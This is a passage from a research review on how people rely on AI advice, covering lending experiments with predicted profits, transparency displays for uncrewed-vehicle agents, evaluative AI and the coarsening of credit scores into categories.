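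sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*Z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Higher sensitivity means a person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower criterion means the person is more willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose people without an explanation follow 75% of right recommendations and 62% of wrong ones, which gives a gap of 13 points and a sensitivity of 0.37. If they become more willing to follow advice but their sensitivity stays the same, they will follow about 82% of right recommendations when they follow 70.9% of wrong ones. The gap is then 11 points, although their judgement is no worse. In this example, greater willingness accounts for about 2 of the 4.5 points by which the gap narrows at equal accuracy. The rest would require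 sensitivity to fall to about 0.27.

The distinction affects the remedy. A warning about how often the system errs could help if people are too willing to follow its advice, but if they have become less able to tell good advice from bad, it would make them reject good advice along with the bad.

### How the pilot compares with other experiments

Schoeffer and colleagues break down two earlier experiments with two-option decisions in enough detail to calculate the gap. In one, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), participants without an explanation followed 67% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. When feature-based explanations highlighted only task-relevant features, participants followed 66% of right recommendations and 55% of wrong ones, and the gap fell to 11 points. Explanations that highlighted gendered features made people follow fewer of both the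 right and wrong recommendations, and the gap was about 14 points. A narrowing of 4.5 points would not be unusual, since explanations without any forecast can have an effect of about that size.

The other experiment, by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), used an AI that was right about 67% of the time, nearly the same as in the lending pilot. With static explanations, participants followed 85% of right recommendations and 87% of wrong ones. With interactive explanations, they followed 86% and 92%. In both cases they followed wrong recommendations slightly more often than right ones, so they would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

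The 2025 article also proposes a score called *Q*, which places a person's accuracy between the lowest possible value (0) and the highest (1) for the number of recommendations they followed. When people follow more advice than the AI's accuracy warrants, as in this case, random choice scores one minus the AI's accuracy (1 − *a*) on average. That is 0.33 here, so the static explanations' score of 0.29 is slightly below chance. Schoeffer and colleagues describe *Q* as independent of the AI's accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The discrimination gap is easier to compare across studies because random choice always averages a gap of zero.

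Participants who each judge only a few loans can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how often a person who can't tell right advice from wrong would do so. By their method, a participant who overrides three of the pilot's 12 recommendations at random has a 24% chance of doing better than the AI, which happens when at least two of the three are wrong. With a single override, the chance is 33%. If a few participants outperformed the AI, that would therefore be weak evidence that the dollar figures, or anything else on the screen, had helped them.

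### What the loans could not show

The participants' lack of expertise limits what the pilot can show about the benefits of predicted outcomes. They knew nothing about the applicants beyond the six features on the screen, so they had no outside information to weigh against the expected profit. They could use the figures only to spot doubtful recommendations, and only if wrong recommendations tended to have smaller margins than right ones. The experiment was therefore much better suited to detecting harm than benefit, and loan officers with real applicants might respond differently.

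Collins's objection that following advice can be reasonable partly applies here too. If participants could not tell which recommendations were wrong, the best policy was to follow all 12, which gives 66.7% accuracy and 100% over-reliance. By that standard, it was sensible for the people who saw predicted outcomes to follow the advice more often. The finding is worrying only to the extent that they could have spotted some of the errors without the predicted outcomes.

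Some of the "wrong" recommendations may also have been right, because the correct answers came from a model's estimates and not from whether the loans were repaid. If one of the four wrong recommendations was in fact sound, a participant who judged every loan perfectly would follow it and be scored as 25% over-reliant. All three groups were scored against the same answers, so such an error wouldn't explain why one group complied more than another, but some of the extra compliance would then have been with good advice.

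The 80.6% reliance rate for negative forecasts covers both right and wrong recommendations, so it shows that people followed the advice more often, but not whether they did so when it was wrong. A negative forecast for a loan also always came with advice to refuse. The comparison groups saw that advice without the figures, so the advice alone can't explain the increase. But any dollar figure supporting a refusal might have had the same effect, whether or not it was a loss.

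An experiment could separate the two explanations by using decisions in which every option loses money. Suppose a lender must either sell a bad debt, at an expected loss of $2,000, or pursue the borrower, at an expected loss of $1,500. The system recommends pursuing the borrower, and this time both options are shown with a loss. If people comply more because they avoid any option marked with a loss, showing the figures should have little effect here. If they comply more because a figure makes the advice seem better founded, showing the figures should have about the same effect as in the pilot.

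Nobody in the pilot saw predicted outcomes without a recommendation. The third group saw both, so its extra compliance could come from the figures alone or from seeing advice and figures that appear to confirm each other. Adding a fourth group that saw only the figures would help distinguish these explanations. Reliance in that group would be measured as the share of loans on which participants chose the option with the better forecast. If they followed wrong forecasts less often than the group that also saw "lend" or "refuse", removing the recommendation could reduce the harm while keeping the information.

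*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* has a design of this kind, although its participants judged whether a theme was present in a text and its displays contained no predicted outcomes. The study recruited 320 people in the UK, of whom 290 remained after exclusions, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group had no AI help, and three saw a recommendation, either alone or with further support. The last group explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. Everyone did the same task, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the form of assistance.

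Comparing options doesn't necessarily protect people from following wrong advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with an alternative, and found about as much over-reliance as with explanations of the AI's choice alone. The paper suggests this may be because, whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was even worse, so participants could only pick the better of two poor options.

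The lending pilot didn't have that problem because it had only two options. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the other option was right, and the screen showed it with its own predicted outcome. People still followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations. Showing the right option helps little if wrong estimates make it look worse than the other one.

Earlier research had found that people over-rely on AI advice less when they decide before seeing it. In the 2024 experiment, however, contrastive explanations shown after a first decision left over-reliance about as high as one-sided explanations did. The paper suggests that the contrastive explanations were more persuasive because participants read why their own choice was worse than the AI's. A predicted-outcome display could have the same effect on a lender who has just decided to grant a loan and then reads that it will lose $150.

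Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalyse an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in which some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. These participants followed the AI less often than people who saw its advice from the start, which brought their reliance closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%, but their final answers were less accurate. An intervention can therefore bring reliance to a suitable level and still make decisions worse, so a new version of the lending study would need to report both reliance and the accuracy of final decisions.

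Jakubik and colleagues announced a larger main study to follow the pilot. By December 2026, neither that study nor an independent replication had come to light. Schöffer's publication lists at KIT, the German university where the pilot's authors worked, and at the University of Groningen include the pilot and the 2025 article on reliance, but not the main study. The 2025 article cites the pilot but reanalyzes three other experiments, none of which tested predicted outcomes.

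## Whether predicted outcomes help people reject a wrong plan, with and without a recommendation

In the lending pilot, people who saw predicted outcomes followed somewhat more wrong recommendations than people who saw none, although chance could explain the difference. Some experiments on uncrewed vehicles suggest the opposite. In these experiments, an automated agent proposes two plans for a mission and recommends one, sometimes the wrong one. The experimenters vary how much of its reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainty the agent shows, usually following the three levels of the SAT model.

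### An agent that lacks the latest news

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants played the operator of several different uncrewed vehicles. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the recommended plan wrong and the agent's second plan the better choice.

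The participants had this information. They received four messages before learning each mission's objective, and two of the four were relevant, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

The simplest display showed only the basic plans, such as searching a sector with a friendly boat. Another added the agent's reasoning, with a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic covering factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed the agent's uncertainty by making parts of the graphic transparent and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

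| | Basic plan | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 45% | 33% | 19% |
| Discrimination gap | 31 points | 54 points | 70 points |
| Reliance | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct choices | 68% | 80% | 86% |

The top two rows show the rates Bhaskara reports, and the others are calculated from these rates, given that each block had five right recommendations and three wrong ones. Participants followed about as many recommendations with the fullest display as with the barest, but they were much better at choosing which ones to follow. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right only 62.5% of the time. The notes on uncertainty significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong recommendations but barely changed how often they followed right ones.

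Participants reported more trust in the agent's decisions with the most detailed display than with the least detailed one. Their trust in its analysis of information stayed the same, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, because the supporting information on screen was always accurate. Workload and response time did not rise.

These results are encouraging for displays that explain more, but the experiment didn't test predicted outcomes separately. The reasoning display gave some similar information, since a plan's speed and coverage are close to its consequences. The last step added information about uncertainty.

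IMPACT, a US military research programme on supervising teams of uncrewed vehicles, came closer to a separate test. In its first study, 53 students completed three blocks of eight missions, and the agent's recommendation was right in five of every eight. One display gave the agent's reasoning. Another added the agent's predictions of how well each plan would do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, along with statements such as "It is expected that Hawk will arrive the quickest". The fullest display also listed the agent's uncertainties and the assumptions it made in their place, for example that the search would be short. Students made more correct choices when the display added projected outcomes to the reasoning, and they scored highest when it also included uncertainty.

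Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, concluded that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty might reduce usability and trust. The students rated the display with projected outcomes easiest to use and the one with uncertainty hardest, though they made their best choices with the uncertainty display. Bhaskara notes that the early account of this work gave no significance tests for these comparisons.

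*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), a later journal article, reports that participants performed better and had better-calibrated trust with the more transparent displays. They didn't report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond. The article lists the three displays as basic information, basic information with reasoning, and both of these with uncertainty. It doesn't list projected outcomes as a separate step, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the improvement.

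A smaller second IMPACT study found no difference in performance between the displays. It therefore did not confirm the earlier gain, though its small sample could easily have missed a real effect.

### Mixed results in other vehicle experiments

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including those by Mercado and Stowers, and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance. Adding information beyond the reasoning had less consistent effects.

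In a 2015 study by Wright and colleagues, participants chose routes for a simulated team of soldiers and tried to save resources. In the second of two experiments, the team also had a robot that used fuel and battery power. Participants used less fuel when the display explained what resources each route would use than when it only colour-coded the routes. When a bar graph also predicted how each choice would affect the total for the mission, they used more fuel than with the explanation alone. Battery use didn't differ significantly, and the displays made no difference to resource use in the first experiment. The fuel result is the clearest case in the review of predicted outcomes making decisions worse, although the participants weren't deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

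In another experiment by Wright and colleagues, from 2016, an agent suggested route changes for a convoy. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog. When it also gave the time it had received this information, the benefit disappeared. The extra detail seems to have made the advice more ambiguous, because participants had to decide for themselves what the age of the information implied. A predicted outcome may be easier to use than such a detail, because it already describes something the person cares about.

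Studies of how well people understand an agent also have conflicting results. In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. When icons showed how much the robot's actions would deplete its resources, participants correctly answered more questions about its reasoning and about what would happen next than when they saw its reasoning alone. They also trusted it more. When the display also showed how uncertain these projections were, the scores no longer differed significantly from those with the simpler displays.

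An earlier experiment with the same kind of robot found no such gain. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups. One saw only the robot's current status, another also saw the reasoning behind its actions, and the last saw projections and uncertainty as well. The groups understood the situation about equally well. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw the reasoning without the projections. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have detected only large differences in understanding.

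The trust results therefore offer designers little guidance. In one experiment trust rose when projections were shown, but in another it rose without them. In Mercado's experiment, trust in the agent's decisions was higher when the display showed uncertainty, but *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which summarises two other studies, reports no further increase from showing it. The displays differed in their graphics and wording as well as their content. In the IMPACT study, participants made the best choices with the display they found least usable, so ratings would have been a poor way to choose between the displays.

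The wider literature on automation transparency is more favourable, though it covers much more than predicted outcomes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and made people depend more on the automation. Accuracy and dependence can both rise if people accept more good advice and only slightly more bad advice, or if they accept less bad advice but enough additional good advice that they accept more overall.

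### Why these results may differ from the lending result

In Mercado's experiment, the operator had information that the agent's recommendation didn't take into account. Suppose the agent predicts that a boat will reach the search area in 12 minutes and a drone in 15, and recommends the boat. An operator who sees these times and reads in a message that rough water will delay the boat by about 5 minutes knows to send the drone instead.

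The lending participants received no such information. If they saw a prediction that a loan would lose $150, they could only judge whether this seemed plausible for someone with that credit score and income.

The two studies also differ in whether the explanation was wrong when the advice was. The supporting information on the vehicle display in Mercado's experiment was always accurate but incomplete, so a participant who knew what was missing could still use it. In the lending pilot, the recommendation came from the predicted outcomes, so when it was wrong, the figures ranked the options wrongly too. To reject the advice, a participant had to doubt the explanation as well.

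The two experiments therefore tested nearly opposite conditions. In Mercado's, people had accurate information and a reason to depart from the advice, conditions favorable to the view that people decide better when they see expected consequences. The lending pilot was more favorable to the view that such figures increase over-reliance, because its figures were inaccurate and people had nothing to check them against. A loan officer's situation is usually somewhere in between. The officer has some information that the model lacks, but some of the model's predictions are wrong for reasons the officer can't see.

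These differences are only possible explanations, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and displays. A lending study could test them by giving half of the participants a relevant piece of news about each applicant, and separately varying whether the model's error is in the displayed figures or comes from not having the news. If predicted outcomes helped people with the news and harmed people without it, that would be good evidence that the effect depends on whether people have something to check the figures against.

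### Information with and without a recommendation

The experiments by Mercado and Stowers always showed a recommendation, so they can't show whether people would have used the extra information better without one. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the extra information both with and without a recommendation. At the University of Western Australia, 142 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission. They completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, in varying order. About a third of the students saw no additional information, another third a medium amount, and the rest a high amount.

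Students compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption, and how easily others could discover them. Each mission gave these measures different weights. A map showed each vehicle's starting values and the conditions that could change them, such as traffic, but only conditions on a vehicle's path affected its values. Students could therefore, in principle, work out the right answer without help.

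The additional information in both the medium and high displays included predicted outcomes for both options. The medium display had bar graphs of the system's final score for each vehicle on each measure, adjusted for conditions on the route. The high display also showed how the system calculated each score, with the starting value, the adjustment and a symbol for its cause. Gegoff and colleagues designed the medium display to match the second level of the SAT model, reasoning, and the high display to match the third, projected outcomes. But the medium display's score for how long each vehicle will take, after allowing for traffic, is already a predicted outcome.

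Unlike the lending display, these displays had no single total, so a student still had to combine time, discoverability and fuel according to the mission's weights. Students could also check the projections, which the lending display didn't allow. Suppose a vehicle has a starting time of 20 and traffic on its path adds 5. If the system overlooks the traffic, its bar shows 20 instead of 25. A student with the medium display can find the error by adding up the values on the map. A student with the high display can also see that the traffic symbol is missing.

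The system recommended the right vehicle in 82.5% of missions. In the rest, its errors were large enough to change the recommendation. It also made errors that didn't affect the recommendation, so that students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake. They had to judge whether the mistake had changed the recommendation.

| Correct vehicle chosen | No additional information | Medium or high information |
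|---|---|---|
| Without a recommendation | about 83% | 86% |
| With a recommendation | about 85% | 91% |

The figures for students without additional information are calculated from rounded averages and group sizes, so they could be off by two or three points. Overall, students chose correctly in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one, which is between two and three more missions in a block of 60. They also made correct choices slightly faster with a recommendation, in 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4. Students who had both a recommendation and additional information did clearly better than the system, which was right 82.5% of the time, so they must have caught many of its errors.

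Additional information significantly improved students' accuracy when they had a recommendation (p = 0.01), but not when they lacked one. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the reverse. However, the two improvements, roughly six points with a recommendation and three without, did not differ significantly (p = 0.28), so the results do not establish that projected outcomes help only alongside a recommendation. They do count against the idea that people would use the information much better without a recommendation.

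Students seemed to check the information slightly more closely without a recommendation. After each mission, those with additional information reported whether it had been accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one (p = 0.04). The difference is less than one mission in a block of 60, and it didn't lead to better vehicle choices.

This question about accuracy may also have affected the main result. Only students who saw additional information had to answer it, and it gave them a reason to check the system's calculations. Some of their advantage over the other group might have come from this checking instead of the graphs. In ordinary use, lenders don't have to report whether the expected profit they see is sound. Students also found out after every mission whether they had chosen correctly and whether any advice they received had been right. Over 60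 missions, they learned far more about the system's errors than participants in the lending pilot could learn from three practice loans.

The extra detail in the high display didn't significantly improve accuracy over the medium one, but it made decisions easier, apparently because students no longer had to reconstruct the working themselves. Correct choices took 15.7 seconds instead of 19.9, and students rated their workload at 52.9 out of 100 instead of 59.3. They also trusted the high display more, rating it 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.14 for the medium one. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so people can benefit from a system without trusting it much.

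When students saw the information alongside a recommendation, they became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with advice in general. Overall accuracy does not separate these two effects. Sensitivity, which measures how well students told right advice from wrong, ranged from 1.97 to 2.53 across the displays. A person with no leaning towards agreeing or disagreeing would follow 84% of right recommendations and 16% of wrong ones at 1.97, and 90% and 10% at 2.53. A greater readiness to agree would raise both shares. In this experiment, the benefit of better judgement outweighed the harm from agreeing more often.

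This pattern isn't unusual in studies of this kind. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually improves the use of advice, but that some earlier studies found no benefit, or found that people used advice less accurately because they agreed with it too readily. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used the same kind of vehicle task and found that transparency improved accuracy, but showing how confident the automation was in its advice did not.

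That seems to conflict with Mercado's experiment, in which notes on uncertainty helped people reject wrong plans. The content of the notes may explain the difference. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows what to look for in the latest messages, whereas a general statement of low confidence only warns that something may be wrong. A predicted outcome of "−$150, assuming the applicant keeps the same job" might therefore be more useful than "−$150, low confidence", although none of these experiments tested such wording.

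### Evidence for each option instead of advice

The Western Australian results favour keeping the recommendation, but other researchers have argued for removing it. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller argues that most decision-support systems behave like Bluster, yet when he described the two friends during a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

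Miller's alternative is called evaluative AI. Such a system may narrow a long list of options to a few plausible ones, and it gives evidence for and against whichever the person wants to examine, but it doesn't necessarily recommend one. Miller bases the idea on research by Klein and colleagues into how experts decide. Experts tend to think of a few likely options by intuition, then look for evidence that supports or undermines each. A recommendation can interrupt this by fixing a person's attention on one option. An explanation that gives only evidence for that option and against the rest makes this worse.

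According to Miller, the proposal is meant for medium- or high-stakes decisions that don't come up too often, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A surgeon planning an operation might fit, but a loan officer with 60 applications to process in a morning would not.

Evidence for an option differs from its predicted outcome. A steady job is evidence that an applicant will repay, while +$630 is what the lender can expect to earn by lending. An applicant may have ten points in favour and two against and still be a bad risk, if the two are serious enough. A list of evidence can help a doctor decide which disease a patient has without showing what any treatment would do. Miller's criteria for good decision support include, as separate tasks, helping people identify the possible outcomes of each option, judge how likely they are and see their value to those affected. A predicted-outcome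 display could help with these tasks, but it wouldn't supply the evidence that lets someone challenge the predictions.

Removing the recommendation may also make less difference when the display shows predicted outcomes. If a screen shows +$630 for lending and $0 for refusing, anyone who wants to maximise profit can see which option the system would recommend, even without the word "lend". This is less obvious when the outcomes have different units. A vehicle that arrives sooner but is easier to discover might be right for one mission and wrong for another. Miller's proposal therefore fits predicted outcomes best in decisions like choosing between an operation and tablets, where the person has to weigh pain relief against days in hospital.

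### Tests of evaluative AI

The experiments on evaluative AI have tested evidence rather than predicted outcomes, and their results conflict. In a 2024 experiment, Le and colleagues asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features of each house. People who saw evidence for several possible answers but no recommendation made better decisions than people who saw a recommendation or an explanation alone, and took no longer.

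Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, criticised that task as subjective and compared more versions of the idea. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus, up to £6. One group had no AI help. The other groups saw the AI's estimate, evidence for and against a high income, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence on request. The buttons represented evaluative AI because they let people decide what to look at and when.

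He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance of a high income and the actual outcome (1 for a high income, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178.

| Help received | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
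| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average, but the groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.154), so the experiment doesn't show that it did harm. Kornowicz planned the sample to detect medium-sized differences, so smaller ones could have been missed. The AI was also only slightly better than people without help, which left it little room to improve their estimates.

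Only 57 of the 91 people given the buttons (62.6%) opened all the evidence for all four individuals, even with just four cases and a bonus at stake. When participants later described how they had made their estimates, 92% of those without AI help mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55% of those with the buttons. Removing the recommendation evidently didn't make people think about every case in detail. Some didn't open all the evidence, and others may have relied on it instead of examining the facts themselves.

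The "recommendation" in this experiment was a prediction, such as a 70% chance of a high income, rather than advice on what to do or the predicted outcome of a choice. The experiment therefore compared a forecast with the evidence behind it, and gives little evidence on whether to add a recommendation such as "lend" to a display of expected profits.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller compared AI help with and without a recommendation, looking for effects that might not show up in accuracy. The 290 participants looked for themes in sets of 16 words, with feedback in ten training trials and without it in ten test trials. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Of the three groups that saw its recommendation, one saw only that, one also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one had tools for exploring other interpretations.

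The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, the ability to tell true themes from false ones. They did differ in their criterion, which is how much evidence they needed before saying that a theme was present. It was 0.19 lower among people who saw only a recommendation than among people who had no help. It was 0.21 lower when the recommendation came with exploration tools and 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation. Among people who explored without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per trial, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

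The exploration tools did not restore the original threshold when a recommendation was also present, so the recommendation probably caused the shift. Participants who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes, but the recommendation shifted their thresholds no less. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* interprets this as a sign that expertise offers no protection, but the participants were members of the public, and knowledge of word puzzles differs from the professional expertise of a loan officer or doctor.

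People without help were very cautious in this task and tended to say that no theme was present, so a slightly lower threshold could bring them closer to a balanced standard. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

A display that makes a lender more accurate can still reduce its profit. Suppose a lender has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16, and considers 1,000 applicants who would repay and 1,000 who would default. The lender approves about 25% of the good applicants and 4.8% of the bad ones. If a new display lowers the criterion by 0.34, these shares rise to about 37% and 9.3%, and correct decisions rise from 60% to 64%. But the 120 extra good loans earn $216,000 at $1,800 each, while the 45 extra bad loans lose $270,000 at $6,000 each, leaving the lender $54,000 worse off.

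## What credit and hiring experiments show about the form of a prediction

Designers can present a model's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying to a lender as a percentage, a category such as "high risk", a recommendation or an expected profit. Experiments in lending suggest that the form affects decisions, and that the most detailed form isn't always the most useful.

### An exact score or a category

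In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether professionals decide better when they see less information. They recruited 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. The specialists saw details such as the loan amount, the applicant's age and income, and three credit scores. They earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refused one that the borrower hadn't. The right answers therefore came from repayment records, whereas the pilot by Jakubik and colleagues used a model's estimates. The records covered only loans that Home Credit had granted.

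After ten practice loans, each specialist judged ten loans with each of five displays, in random order. One display gave no AI help. Another gave the model's exact estimate of the chance of repayment, which is a risk score. The other three showed only whether the estimate was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Approving a bad loan cost the same as refusing a good one, so the break-even chance of repayment was 50%, and the display with the 50% threshold amounted to a recommendation. No display gave the expected payoff of approving or refusing.

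| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.8% |
| Exact chance of repayment | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the model would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists were right more often with the 50% category than with the exact score, by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 7.3). Allowing for some loans being harder to judge than others reduces this advantage to 2.9 points, which is still statistically significant. The exact score's advantage over no help could easily be due to chance. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per loan with the 50% category, about three seconds less than with the exact score.

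Most specialists approved a loan whenever their own final estimate was above 50%, so they understood the rule. Their mistakes came from giving too much weight to their own reading of the application when they formed that estimate, although the model had the same facts and their reading added nothing to its score. The 50% category helped mainly by getting them to approve good borrowers they would otherwise have refused, especially when their own estimate was in the middle.

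When Dreyfuss and Hoong later offered a choice of display, 69 specialists chose the exact score, 45 chose a category and 35 chose no AI help. Moving from the exact score to the 50% category raised men's accuracy by 4.8 points but women's by only 1.4. Using a statistical model of the specialists' past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist a personal threshold would add another 2.5 points on average.

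### How less detail can improve a decision

Dreyfuss and Hoong call their method calibrated coarsening. It replaces a detailed signal with a few categories, and the designer chooses the boundaries to improve people's decisions.

Suppose a specialist gives their own estimate twice the weight of the model's, although the model's alone would be the best guide. The break-even point is 50%, as in the experiment. On average, applicants scoring above 50% have an 80% chance of repaying, and those scoring below it have a 25% chance. A specialist who sees only the category uses these averages in place of the exact score.

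| Specialist's own estimate | Model's estimate | Right decision | With the exact score | With the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | Approve | Refuse (combined estimate 45%) | Approve (53%) |
| 60% | 45% | Refuse | Approve (55%) | Refuse (48%) |
| 30% | 95% | Approve | Approve (52%) | Refuse (47%) |

The first applicant's score of 55% is too weak to overcome the specialist's doubts. The message "above 50%" groups this applicant with much stronger ones, so the evidence looks stronger and the specialist makes the right decision. The same grouping hurts the third applicant, because a score of 95% would have persuaded the specialist but "above 50%" doesn't. Whether the category helps overall depends on how many applicants of each kind there are.

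If a designer knew the specialist's own estimate in every case, some threshold would always beat the exact score for a specialist who weighs the evidence wrongly. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove this under fairly mild assumptions about how people interpret categories. In practice the designer has to set one threshold without knowing these estimates, so a threshold is no longer guaranteed to beat the exact score.

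Moving that threshold changes both which applicants the model puts above it and how convincing each message is. "Above 70%" is a stronger reason to approve than "above 50%", but "below 70%" is a weaker reason to refuse than "below 50%", because it includes some applicants who will probably repay. The specialists' approval rates followed this pattern.

According to the theory, the best single threshold is close to the point at which someone who knew only the score would break even. That point was 50% in the experiment and would be 77% for the $10,000 loan in the earlier example. The approximation works well if a small shift in the threshold hardly changes who follows the message, and if the cases where people follow it are similar to the rest.

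Specialists did worse with the exact score than with the category, which challenges the claim that more information cannot hurt. The score contains everything in the category, since anyone who reads 63% can see that it is above 50%. The claim assumes an ideal user, and Dreyfuss and Hoong agree that the exact score is best for anyone who combines the evidence correctly. Their experiment suggests that experienced professionals often don't, and that they don't simply follow the model's verdict when that would give better results.

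The experiment was particularly favorable to categories because the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. A lender who has heard that an applicant's employer is in trouble needs to know whether the chance of repayment before the news was 85% or 95%, and "above 77%" does not distinguish between them. In 2025 Dreyfuss and Hoong were running further experiments in which people had information of their own, such as from an interview.

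*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the full prediction for the rest, but giving people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment online with a fact-checking task, and Dreyfuss and Hoong report that coarsening brought no benefit there. The two experiments differed in their participants, tasks and category wording, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

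*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) uses mathematics to study how a designer can choose what to reveal to a person who misreads evidence. The designer can sometimes lead that person to the best decisions anyway, but misreading is hardest to correct in the decisions where good information is most valuable. In AI-assisted lending, coarsening the information (showing less detail) improves decisions under some conditions, but under others it inevitably loses part of what an ideal lender could have earned.

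An expected profit is both a category and an exact figure. The plus sign in "+$630" shows that the applicant is above the break-even point, and the amount shows by how much, so the lender doesn't have to work out the 77% threshold. But the specialists already knew their threshold and still misjudged applicants near it, so a lender might overrule a small figure such as +$84 as readily as they overruled a score of 55%. The word "lend" on its own might be more persuasive, which would help lenders whose doubts are unfounded but harm those whose doubts are justified. No display in the experiment combined the category with the exact score, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a figure to a recommendation would undo the category's benefit.

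### Scores with reasons

In 2019 Green and Chen compared several ways of showing people an algorithm's risk estimates for loan applicants and for defendants awaiting trial. They showed the risk, and in some versions the reasons for it, but not the result of each possible decision. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) lists this work among the many studies in which explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy.

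Later studies compared more kinds of reasons. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI help, and another saw the AI's prediction and confidence for each loan. Four more groups also saw reasons, given as similar past cases, influential features, rules or counterfactual explanations. These reasons all concerned the prediction, and none gave the expected outcomes of accepting and rejecting the loan.

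Feature-based explanations didn't make people more accurate. Counterfactual explanations, which describe how the application would have to differ for the model to change its answer, did better, even though participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactual explanations relied on it more and found the task less demanding. They may have recognised good predictions, or they may have been more willing to follow any prediction, which would also increase reliance when the AI was right. High AI confidence also made people follow predictions more often, so an inaccurate confidence figure could do real harm. Participants said they gave the most weight to the facts about the loan, then to the explanation, and the least to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

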